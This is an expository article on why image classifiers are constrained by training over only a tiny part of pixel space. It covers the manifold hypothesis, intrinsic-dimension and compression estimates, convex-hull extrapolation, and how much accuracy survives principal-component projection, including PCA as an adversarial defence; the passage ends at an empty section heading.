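# The low-dimensional structure of natural data and why classifiers are untrained over most of input space

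## Input space, natural data and what training fixes

An image classifier is a program that takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Engineers train one by adjusting a neural network's weights, which are its internal numbers, until its outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. These examples are pictures of something, and such pictures make up a tiny fraction of the images a grid of pixels can show. The classifier also returns probabilities for all the other images, including those that look like television static to a person, but training constrains those probabilities only loosely.

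### Images as points

A greyscale image of 256×256 pixels is a list of 65,536 brightness values. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, treated such an image as a point in a space with 65,536 coordinates. A 32×32 colour image, the format of the benchmark CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), has 3,072 coordinates, because each of its 1,024 pixels has three colour values. The number of coordinates is the ambient dimension, $D$. If every value runs from 0 to 1, the input space, which is the set of all possible images, is the $D$-dimensional cube $[0,1]^D$.

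The input space of 32×32 colour images with 256 levels per value contains $256^{3072}$ different images, or about $10^{7398}$. In *The statistics of natural images*, Ruderman (1994) noted that even a patch of 4×4 pixels with 16 grey levels allows more than $10^{19}$ patterns, and that learning how natural patches are distributed over them would take many times that number of examples. He also noted that images drawn at random on a computer almost never contain even a tree. He compared the set of natural images to beer foam, a mesh of thin films that runs through the whole glass but takes up almost none of its volume.

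### What a classifier computes and what training adjusts

The last layer of a classifier produces one score $z_c$ for each class, a number of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the scores for an input $x$ into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying all three scores by five raises the top probability above 0.99. The probabilities always add up to one, so a classifier with ten animal classes divides all of the probability among those ten animals even when the input is random noise. A high probability reflects a wide gap between scores and does not measure whether the input resembles anything in the training set.

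Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For $N$ training images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the usual loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Gradient descent computes the slope of $L$ with respect to every weight, moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces $L$, and repeats. $L$ is a sum over the training images only, so it does not depend on the output at any other point of the cube. Changing the weights still changes the output at those other points, because the same weights produce all the outputs.

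In the simplest classifier each class has one weight per pixel value, and its score is $z_c = w_c \cdot x$. One step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, is then

$$w_c \leftarrow w_c + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\mathbb{1}[y_i = c] - p(c \mid x_i)\big)\, x_i$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[y_i = c]$ equals 1 if image $i$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the bracket is a number. Each step therefore adds a weighted sum of the training images to $w_c$.

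### The manifold hypothesis

*Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) states the hypothesis that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a low-dimensional manifold. A manifold is a surface, possibly curved, that looks flat from close up. An example is a sheet of paper bent into a wave and hung in a room. A position in the room takes three numbers and a position on the sheet takes two, so the ambient dimension is 3 and the intrinsic dimension is 2. The difference, called the codimension, is 1, which is the number of independent directions leading off the sheet. A wire in the same room has intrinsic dimension 1 and codimension 2.

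A manifold with fewer dimensions than the input space has no volume in that space. Noise gives real data some thickness around the manifold, and the fraction of the input space they fill then depends heavily on the codimension, which is the number of independent directions that leave the manifold. If the data fill a tenth of the available width in each of those directions, they fill a tenth of the input space when the codimension is 1 and $10^{-3000}$ of it when the codimension is 3,000.

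Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use a definition of intrinsic dimension that needs no picture. Let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the share of the data within distance $r$ of a point $x$. Then

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

If one halves the radius, the share falls to a half on a wire, a quarter on a sheet and an eighth in a solid block, and the exponent of 2 in that fall is the dimension. (Estimating it from a finite sample is another matter, and the common estimators come out too low in high dimensions.)

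A standard example is a set of 698 greyscale pictures of a sculpted face, each 64×64 pixels and so a point in 4,096 dimensions. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) explains that two parameters describe the camera's position and one describes the lighting, so most researchers take the intrinsic dimension to be 3. That leaves a codimension of 4,093, much of which comes from the camera's resolution. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) constructs a family of images with a single varying parameter and shows that the ambient dimension grows with resolution while the intrinsic dimension stays at one. This holds only roughly for real photographs, since a sharper camera also picks up texture that a coarser one blurs away.

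Fefferman and colleagues attribute the low-dimensional structure of natural data to physical constraints on the source, and give speech sounds as another example besides images. They also cite a study of many 3×3 image patches, which have nine coordinates each and lie close to a two-dimensional surface.

Schulte and Rügamer write that the validity of the manifold hypothesis "remains debated", and they describe evidence for an amended version in which each class of images has its own manifold, unconnected to the others and with its own dimension. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns that people in machine learning use the word "manifold" loosely, without the guarantees of the mathematical definition. This looseness matters little for the question of how much of the input space the training examples cover, because Ruderman's foam, though not a smooth sheet, leaves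 the space just as empty as one would.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the straight lines along which data vary most. Four two-pixel images are enough to show how it works: (5, 4), (4, 5), (2, 1) and (1, 2).

The mean image is (3, 3). Subtracting it leaves (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). The covariance matrix $C$ holds the average products of these centred coordinates:

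$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each pixel has a variance of 2.5, and the off-diagonal 2 is their covariance, which is positive because the two pixels tend to brighten together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of $C$, the directions it stretches without turning. Here they are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with a stretch factor (eigenvalue) of 4.5, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with an eigenvalue of 0.5. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its direction. The total variance is 5, so the first component, overall brightness, has an explained variance of 4.5/5, or 90%.

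Projecting an image onto the first component keeps its position along that direction and discards the rest. The images (5, 4), (4, 5) and (9, 0) all become (4.5, 4.5), even though (9, 0) is far from all four examples.

A direction that explains little of the variance can still hold all the information a task needs. In the same toy data, the discarded 10% contains everything that distinguishes images with a brighter left pixel from images with a brighter right pixel, so a classifier given only the projected images could do no better than guess at which was which. PCA also finds only flat structure. Fefferman and colleagues point out that it works well for data near a linear subspace (a flat sheet of any dimension) and badly for data near a curved manifold. For example, one number is enough to locate a point on a circle, but when points are spread evenly around the circle, each of the two principal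 components explains 50% of their variance. Photographs of faces also lie near a curved manifold. The pixel-by-pixel average of two faces generally looks noisy or implausible, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, so the straight line between them leaves the manifold. A set of images can therefore have a low intrinsic dimension and still need many principal components.

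### Early measurements

Vision researchers had measured the structure of natural images well before anyone connected it with the failures of neural networks. Ruderman traces the modern work to Kretzmer's 1952 statistics of television pictures. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, analysed six photographs from England and Greece that showed no buildings or roads. He broke each into wave patterns from coarse to fine and found that the amplitude fell roughly as $1/f$, where $f$ is the number of light-dark cycles across the picture, and the power as $1/f^2$. In random static, both are the same at every frequency. Field acknowledged that six pictures are a small sample, but Ruderman lists several other studies that found about the same power law, the earliest being Deriugin's 1957 measurements of television signals. The power law means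 that coarse patterns carry most of the variance, so a few principal components can capture much of the variance in images.

Turk and Pentland built a face recogniser on that fact. Sirovich and Kirby had shown in 1987 that about 40 principal components described 115 cropped face pictures with an error of about 2% per pixel. Turk and Pentland called such components "eigenfaces" and used seven of them to tell 16 people apart, with one training picture per person. The system was right about 96% of the time when the lighting changed, 85% when the head tilted and 64% when its size in the picture changed.

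They also found a problem that researchers still work on. Projection discards everything outside the seven components, so an unlimited number of images share the same seven numbers as a given face, and many of them look nothing like a face. To detect these images, they measured how far an image lies from its own projection, a check that a standard softmax classifier lacks. Two training faces scored 29.8 and 58.5, and an image of something else scored 5,217.4.

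### Adversarial perturbations and robust accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that makes the classifier's top class wrong. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the most common definition of "small" for CIFAR-10, which is that no colour value may change by more than 8/255 of its range. People barely notice such a change, if at all. Even if all 3,072 values shift by the full amount, the image moves only about 1.7 in the cube, where two points picked at random lie about 23 apart.

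Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly both unaltered and under every allowed perturbation. Testers can't try every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attack algorithms and count an image as safe if every attack fails. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower. One ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested labelled 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

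A perturbation can move an image along the data manifold, for instance by slightly turning the head in a portrait, or push it off. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class form a manifold of roughly 20 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional input space. If so, a random perturbation would have, on average, less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold. But attack algorithms do not pick directions at random, so we can't infer from the dimension count alone whether adversarial perturbations point along the manifold or off it.

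### What "untrained" can mean

Calling a classifier untrained over most of input space can mean that training never updated some weights, that it updated them only weakly, or that the classifier's outputs there depend on extrapolation. Researchers have tested all three, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that, for a linear classifier, gradient descent never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to all the data, and that this part never affects the loss. Suppose every training image has two pixels of equal value, and the random starting weights for some class include 0.2 × (1, −1). This part adds nothing to the class's score for any training image, but it adds 1.8 to the score for (9, 0), and training on the same data never removes it.

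Updates are weaker along directions in which the data varies less. *Accelerated Dual Learning by Homotopic Initialization* (2017) shows that, for a quadratic loss, the error still to be removed along a principal component with variance $\lambda$ after $t$ steps of size $\gamma$ is the starting error times $(1-\gamma\lambda)^{2t}$. With the variances of the toy example and a step size of 0.1, less than a thousandth of a percent of the error remains along the first component after ten steps, and 36% remains along the second. Along a component with a variance of 0.0005, about 90% would remain after a thousand steps. More training eventually makes up for a weak update, but not for a missing one. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) shows a similar effect in linear networks with more than one layer. When the weights start small, they first grow along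 a single direction, set by how the inputs correlate with the correct outputs. The perpendicular parts stay near their starting size throughout that phase.

A network can extrapolate even when training has moved every weight a long way, because the training images fix its function only at and around themselves. Countless functions agree in those regions and differ elsewhere. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a trained classifier gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. For ordinary networks, the results still looked like noise to a person. Nothing in the training set had tied such images to "cat" or any other class, so the confident answer was a by-product of fitting the weights to photographs.

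## How little of pixel space natural images fill

Researchers have measured the natural part of input space in two ways. They have used lossless compression to roughly count natural images, and the distances between neighbouring images to estimate how many directions they vary in. Both results are tiny compared with the whole space, but for CIFAR-10 they differ from each other by more than two thousand orders of magnitude. This is largely because lossless compression has to encode all the noise in a photograph, which barely affects the distance estimate.

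### Counting images by compressing them

A lossless code turns an image into a string of bits from which every pixel value can be recovered exactly. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so a code that uses $n$ bits per image can cover at most $2^n$ images. For example, there are 16 possible two-pixel images with four grey levels. If a camera produces only the four whose pixels match, two bits can identify each one, and these natural images make up $2^2/2^4$, or a quarter, of the total.

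The sum for the $2^{24576}$ possible 32×32 colour images works the same way. If a code averages $b$ bits on each of the 3,072 values of a natural image, there are roughly $2^{3072b}$ typical ones, and their share of the input space is

$$\frac{2^{3072b}}{2^{24576}} = 2^{-3072(8-b)}$$

At an illustrative $b = 3$, that is $2^{9216}$ images and a share of $2^{-15360}$.

The best codes use a neural network to assign each image a probability $p(x)$, then encode the image in about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so common kinds of image get short codes. Li, Basri and Kluger (2025) built such a network for CIFAR-10 in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps*. It models images from coarse to fine. In theory it needs at most 2.35 bits per value on average, and their working compressor needed 2.37, among the lowest published figures. The compressor needs extra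 bits to start, so this average holds for a large batch but not for a single picture. Shen, Gan and Ling (2025) later reported 2.50 in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, without adding altered copies of images to the training set. The conventional image format FLIF needs 4.14.

| Code | Bits per value | Typical images | Share of input space |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIF | 4.14 | $2^{12718}$ | about $10^{-3570}$ |
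| Illustration | 3 | $2^{9216}$ | about $10^{-4624}$ |
| Li and colleagues | 2.37 | $2^{7281}$ | about $10^{-5206}$ |

Differences in method can change these figures, but not by enough to matter here. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, warn that how the images are prepared and how the probabilities are computed can each change a result by half a bit per value or more. For CIFAR-10, half a bit per value changes the exponent by 1,536 out of about 17,300. The paper's model, trained on 64×64 greyscale ImageNet photographs, gives about $10^{5180}$ natural images out of $10^{9860}$ possible ones.

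A more serious problem with the word "typical" is that the calculation assumes natural images all have about the same probability. Suppose instead that a randomly drawn natural image takes 1 bit per value half the time and 5 bits per value the other half. The average is still 3, so the calculation still gives $2^{9216}$ images. But each image that takes 5 bits per value has a probability of about $2^{-15360}$, so it takes about $2^{15359}$ of them to make up half of the total probability. An average code length can therefore badly understate the number of natural images when code lengths vary a lot, as Guth and colleagues found they do. Even in this example, though, natural images fill only $2^{-9217}$ of the space.

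### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimator. For each image, the estimator uses only the distance $r_1$ to the nearest other image in the collection and the distance $r_2$ to the second nearest.

Suppose the data near some image are spread evenly over a surface of dimension $d$. Draw a ball around the image that just reaches its second neighbour. The ball contains one other data point, the nearest neighbour, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the part of the surface inside. The amount of surface within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies closer than $r_2/\mu$ is $(1/\mu)^d$. In other words,

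$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-d}$$

How densely the data are packed has dropped out, which is the method's main attraction. (Facco and colleagues reach the same law by comparing the volumes of successive shells around a point.) If we take logarithms, the chance that $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ exceeds $s$ is $e^{-ds}$, an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. The average over $N$ images therefore estimates $1/d$, and

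$$d \approx \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln (r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}$$

Suppose four images have second neighbours that are 1.05, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times as far away as their nearest neighbours. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.049, 0.182, 0.405 and 0.693, which add up to 1.33, so $d$ is about 4/1.33, or 3. Four images are far too few in practice, since the typical error is about half of the estimate. High dimensions are hard to measure because the estimate depends on small differences between nearly equal distances. The median ratio is 2 for points on a wire, but only 1.035 in 20 dimensions.

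Facco and colleagues estimate $d$ by fitting a straight line to the distribution of ratios after dropping the largest 10%. On artificial 20-dimensional data with many outliers, dropping those ratios raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. They got 3.5 for pictures of a sculpted face, whose accepted dimension is 3, and 13.4 for a set of handwritten "2"s.

### The participation ratio

A different kind of effective dimension uses the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal components:

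$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The toy data with variances of 4.5 and 0.5 have a participation ratio of $5^2/(4.5^2 + 0.5^2)$, or about 1.2. If both variances were 2.5, it would be exactly 2. Guth and colleagues apply the same formula to the wavelet coefficients of a single image, which record its detail at different scales, and divide by the number of coefficients to measure what share of them accounts for most of that detail.

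The participation ratio can be higher or lower than the intrinsic dimension. Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, although a circle is one-dimensional. Data with a variance of 100 along one component and 1 along each of a hundred others vary in 101 directions, but their participation ratio is only about 4. The ratio summarizes well how unevenly the variance is divided, but it is a poor guide to the dimension of a curved surface.

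### Measured dimensions of standard image collections

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied a generalisation of the two-neighbour formula to several standard image collections, including MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The generalised formula averages $\ln(r_k/r_j)$ over all neighbours $j$ closer than the $k$-th, and reduces to the formula above at $k=2$. They chose larger values of $k$ because Facco and colleagues' method had given them unreasonable estimates for some natural and generated images.

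| Collection | Values per image | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

The CIFAR-10 estimate doubles from 13 in the first column to 26 in the last, so I wouldn't rely on any single entry. The codimension barely changes, from 3,059 to 3,046.

Nobody knows the true dimension of a set of photographs, so Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on images whose dimension they could control. They used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 input numbers into a picture, to generate images of basenji dogs with all but 10 of the inputs fixed at zero. The images could therefore vary in at most ten independent ways. As the sample grew, the estimates settled around 10. This is good evidence that the method works on the complicated geometry of pictures. It is weaker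 evidence about photographs, which contain sensor noise that a generator with ten free inputs can't imitate, and it doesn't show whether the method would give an accurate estimate if the true dimension were 500.

They also used the generator to test whether intrinsic or ambient dimension makes learning harder. Classifiers separating basenjis from beagles needed more training images as the number of free inputs to the generator rose from 16 to 128. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels a side, with the number of free inputs fixed, made little or no difference. The enlargement raises the ambient dimension from 768 to 196,608, and the added directions lead off the data manifold. A classifier can therefore do equally well on test images even though its training leaves vastly more of the input space unexamined.

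### Why the count and the dimension disagree

A grid with 256 steps along each dimension has $256^{20} = 2^{160}$ points in 20 dimensions and $2^{344}$ in 43. Both numbers are far smaller than the illustrative count of $2^{9216}$ at 3 bits per value and the count of $2^{7281}$ from the best working code. Reaching $2^{7281}$ with 256 steps per dimension would take about 910 dimensions. With only 20 dimensions, each would need about $2^{364}$ distinguishable positions, far more than a quantity like a camera angle or the brightness of a lamp has.

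Sensor noise explains part of the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that the last two bits of every pixel value are random. No code can shorten random bits, so they add 6,144 bits to the code for each image, and each photograph has $2^{6144}$ versions that people can hardly tell apart. These versions all lie in a small clump, typically about 0.24 from its centre, in a cube where random points are about 23 apart. The noise barely affects the ratio $r_2/r_1$ as long as neighbouring photographs are much farther apart than versions of the same photograph. A code length isn't enough to determine how much of the 2.37 bits encodes noise.

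Fine texture has a similar effect. The exact arrangement of leaves on a tree or gravel on a path can vary in many small ways and takes many bits to record, but the distance between two photographs depends mostly on coarse patterns, which account for most of the variance.

A nearest-neighbour estimate gives the data's dimension at the scale of the gaps between samples. Facco and colleagues showed this with points on a flat sheet, adding slight noise to them in 20 directions. With about 1,000 points, the estimate was 2. As they added more points, neighbours got closer together, noise made up more of the distance between them, and the estimate rose. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise and lets researchers track how the dimension changes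 with scale.

Nobody can collect enough photographs to measure the finest scales this way. In 20 dimensions, halving the distance between neighbours takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as many images, so CIFAR-10 would have to grow from 60,000 images to about 60 billion. Estimators of this kind also underestimate the dimension when samples are small, so the true number of coarse directions may well exceed 26.

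### One manifold, several, or none

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) doubted that this could hold for images, since there is no reason a handwritten 8 should vary in as many ways as a 1. Schulte and Rügamer cite the paper's experiments as evidence for giving each class its own manifold.

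Brown and colleagues tested whether the classes are disconnected by using a limitation of image generators. A generator is a continuous function of its random inputs, so it can't turn a connected set of inputs into disconnected sets of pictures. If the classes are disconnected, a small generator for each class should do better than one generator for all of them, given the same total amount of computation. They compared the results by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones (lower is better). On CIFAR-10, a single generator scored 146.7, separate generators for each class scored 133.3, and separate generators for random groups of images scored 154.7. MNIST and a set of clothing pictures showed the same pattern. But on photographs of house numbers the random split had the best average, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the split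 by class did much worse than a single generator. Brown and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the small number of images per class.

They then estimated the dimension of each class separately, and the estimates varied widely within every collection except the house numbers. Classes with higher estimates were harder to classify.

Guth and colleagues challenge the idea that natural images have a single dimension. In their model, the dimension varies from one image to the next and with how closely one looks. Their network assigns a probability density to every image. Two copies trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave nearly the same values, so the results depend little on which images were used for training. Across 50,000 ImageNet test images, the densities differed by a factor of up to about $10^{14000}$. Small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities, and images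 full of dense texture had the lowest. Textured images still appear in the dataset because there are so many more possible ones, which almost cancels out their lower density.

To measure dimension around an image $x$, they add random noise of variance $t$ to every pixel to get $y$, and ask how well the best possible denoiser recovers $x$:

$$d_{\text{eff}}(x,t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x \mid y] \rVert^2\right]$$

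If $x$ lies on a flat sheet in a room, the denoiser can remove noise perpendicular to the sheet, because every original point lies on the sheet. It can't remove noise along the sheet, because that noise moves $x$ to another point that could also have been the original. The remaining error is $t$ in each of the sheet's two directions, so the formula gives 2.

At each noise level $t$ from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-2}$, the estimated dimension around photographs ranged from nearly 0 to nearly the full 4,096. It was low around pictures with plain backgrounds, while around densely textured ones nearly every direction led to another plausible image. The standard adversarial limit of 8/255 falls within this range of scales, since changing every value by that amount gives a mean squared change of about 0.001. Whether a direction leads off the manifold at that scale may therefore depend on the photograph.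 The estimates are less reliable at the smallest scales, because rounding to 256 levels blurs anything below a variance of about $10^{-5}$. Guth and colleagues also have no proof that their network's densities are close to the true ones.

Guth and colleagues also dispute the usual explanation, given by Pope and colleagues, that learning from images works because images have low intrinsic dimension. They think the dimensions they measured are still too high for that, and conclude that natural images must have some further regularity that nobody has described yet. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) offers one candidate. It models an image as a field in which nearby pixels depend on each other and distant ones may be independent. Under that model, the dimensions of distant regions add up. An image made of 16 independent patches with 20 free directions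 each would have 320 in total, but a learner could study the patches one at a time.

Guth and colleagues' model also appears to conflict with Brown and colleagues' finding that images lie in separate pieces. In the model, lowering an image's contrast raises its density, so one can fade any photograph to plain grey and bring up any other from there without crossing a region of low density. Both findings can be true because faded pictures have a high density but occupy very little volume. A real collection therefore contains few of them, and a generator trained on it would be learning from data with gaps between the classes.

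### Test images outside the convex hull

A classifier's test images almost never lie inside the convex hull of its training images, which is the set of all weighted averages of those images, with non-negative weights that add up to one. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) calls it interpolation when a new image lies inside the hull and extrapolation when it lies outside. Interpolation in this sense therefore can't explain why classifiers work well on most test images.

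Bárány and Füredi studied points drawn uniformly at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions. They proved that, as $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the convex hull of $N$ earlier points unless $N$ exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$. This threshold is about $10^{13}$ points for $d = 100$ and $10^{459}$ for $d = 3072$.

Low intrinsic dimension alone doesn't put new points inside the convex hull of the training data. Training points on a circle are the corners of a polygon, and any new point on the circle lies outside that polygon, even if it is between two of them. The dimension that matters is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, as Balestriero and colleagues confirmed in simulations with a one-dimensional curve that winds through more and more dimensions.

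Real images behaved the same way. On MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images shrank exponentially as the researchers kept more pixel values, and it was negligible well before they reached the full image. They also tried the 512 features computed by a network trained on ImageNet. With 10 of these features chosen at random, 92% of CIFAR test images were inside the hull. With 20 features, 21% were inside, and with 30, none were.

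Classifiers label most of these test images correctly, so an input can lie outside the hull and still be natural and correctly classified. How far outside it lies may matter more than whether it is outside. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that all test images in image classification fall outside the hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". An input inside the hull can also be unnatural, since the average of two faces is in the hull by definition but looks implausible.

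## How much accuracy survives when images are reduced to a few principal components

The dimension estimates for CIFAR-10 count directions along a surface that may curve, whereas principal components are straight. To measure how much accuracy a few components preserve, researchers project every image onto a chosen set of them, discard the rest and train a classifier on the result. On handwritten digits, a few dozen of the 784 components preserve nearly all the accuracy. On photographs, keeping only a handful of components loses most of it, and a classifier trained only on components that carry 2% of the variance is fairly accurate.

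### Handwritten digits

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, tested this on MNIST. They used only the first $k$ principal components of the training images to train a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, and a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with flat boundaries.

| Components kept | Neural network | Linear classifier |
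|---|---|---|
| None removed, no PCA | 97.47% | 91.52% |
| 784 | 97.32% | 91.54% |
| 331 | 97.35% | 91.37% |
| 100 | 97.36% | 90.89% |
| 80 | 97.25% | 90.64% |
| 60 | 97.38% | 90.47% |
| 40 | 96.71% | 89.03% |

Keeping all 784 components only rotates the data and loses no information, so the 0.15-point gap between the first two rows gives an idea of how much accuracy varies for other reasons. From 784 components down to 60, accuracy stays within 0.07 points of the second row. At 40 components, it is 0.76 points below that of the network trained on raw pixels, which means about 30% more errors (3.29% of test images instead of 2.53%). Bhagoji and colleagues report an accuracy loss of about 0.5–2% in most of their experiments.

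They also tested recordings from a smartphone's motion sensors, with 561 measurements per example and six activities, such as walking and sitting. A linear classifier got 96.67% right with all the measurements, 94.37% with 70 components and 91.11% with 30. The error rate with 30 components was more than two and a half times the rate with all 561 measurements, so data other than photographs don't always compress as well as digits either.

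### Dropping components as a defence

Bhagoji and colleagues wanted to make classifiers harder to fool, and their argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x + b$. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along component $i$ and $w_i$ the weight the classifier gives it. Images typically differ by about $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ along that component, which changes the score by about $|w_i|\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. For two components to influence the score equally, their weights must therefore satisfy

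$$|w_i| \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}$$

Suppose images have a standard deviation of 10 along one component and 0.1 along another. For a change of one standard deviation to move the score by 1, the classifier needs a weight of 0.1 on the first component and 10 on the second. But an attacker can shift an image by any amount in any direction, however little natural images vary there. A shift of 0.1 changes the score by 0.01 along the first component and by 1 along the second. Removing the low-variance components before training discards some information the classifier could use, but it also denies the attacker the directions with the largest weights.

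In a linear classifier trained on MNIST, many of the principal components with the least variance had large weights, and weights tended to shrink as variance grew. The first component was an exception. It had the largest weight because it lines up closely with the difference between the class averages.

The defence worked well for linear classifiers. With 80 components, an attacker who knew about the projection needed perturbations of length 0.95 instead of 0.16 to fool the classifier on half of the test images. The neural network gained less. With 40 components, the length needed to fool it on 90% of images rose from 1.5 to 2.16. Bhagoji and colleagues found only a marginal improvement for a convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels. They suspected that the projection removes some of the local information such networks use.

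In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt the defence and found that a 25-component model was nearly three times as robust as the 784-component one, but less robust than almost any ordinary convolutional network. They also turned projected digits back into images and trained a convolutional network on those. With 25 or more components, it reached 99% accuracy but was no more robust than the same kind of network without the projection. The defence had mostly made up for a weakness of the small network it started from, and adversarial perturbations were still easy to find within the high-variance components.

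### Natural photographs

Prach and Lampert (2024) did the same kind of test on CIFAR-10 in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They projected the training and test images onto different sets of principal components, converted the projections back into 32×32 images, and trained new convolutional networks on each resulting set of images.

Prach and Lampert trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network, which is designed so that the distance between its score vectors for two inputs is never greater than the distance between the inputs. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can therefore change the gap between two scores by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$. If the correct class leads every other class by more than that, no perturbation of that length can change the answer. The certified robust accuracy is the share of images that pass this check. It is a lower bound on the true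 robust accuracy, while running attacks gives an upper bound. Prach and Lampert used $\epsilon = 36/255$, or about 0.14, which is about a twelfth of the maximum length allowed under the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% |
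| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | 39% | 0% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% |
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 93% |

The first 16 components account for nearly three quarters of the variance, but a network trained on them classifies fewer than half of the test images correctly. It labeled 99% of its training images correctly, so 16 numbers are enough to tell those images apart, but it generalized poorly to new photographs.

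Keeping 16 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 components is a much more severe reduction than keeping 40 of MNIST's 784, so the 512-component result gives a fairer comparison. Keeping 512 components, a sixth of the total, preserves 98% of the variance but raises the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 6% to 9%. On MNIST, the neural network loses almost no accuracy with a thirteenth of the components.

The remaining 2,560 components hold 2% of the variance and give 85% accuracy. Adding back the first 16 components raises the share of variance from 2% to 74% but improves accuracy by only one percentage point. Even the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, give 39% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 10%.

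Components 1–512 and 513–3,072 share no directions, yet each set gives at least 85% accuracy, so they must contain much of the same information about the classes. This is possible because principal components are uncorrelated but not independent. In the first section's example of points spread evenly around a circle, the two coordinates are uncorrelated, but knowing one leaves only two possible values for the other. Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Components*, trained networks to predict some of an image's principal components from the others, and found such dependencies in natural and medical images. Object outlines are a likely source of these dependencies. A sharp edge contributes to both coarse and fine patterns, so either kind gives clues to its position.

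Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, found an even stronger effect on TinyImageNet, a collection of 64×64 colour photographs in 200 classes. They also projected both the training and the test images before training. The highest-variance components, which together hold 90% of the total variance, gave a test accuracy of 45%. The lowest-variance components, which together hold 20%, gave 55%. The two sets overlap, but the second excludes the components that hold the top 80% of the variance.

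High-variance components are more useful to a classifier than the same number of low-variance ones. In Prach and Lampert's results, the first 512 components gave 91% accuracy, while the last 1,024 gave 39%. Comparing components by their share of the variance can hide this, because a small share at the bottom covers far more components than a large share at the top. On CIFAR-10, the top 72% of the variance is in 16 components and the bottom 28% is spread over the other 3,056. Those low-variance components are still useful together, because the information in photographs is spread across thousands of them.

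### Why variance is not class information

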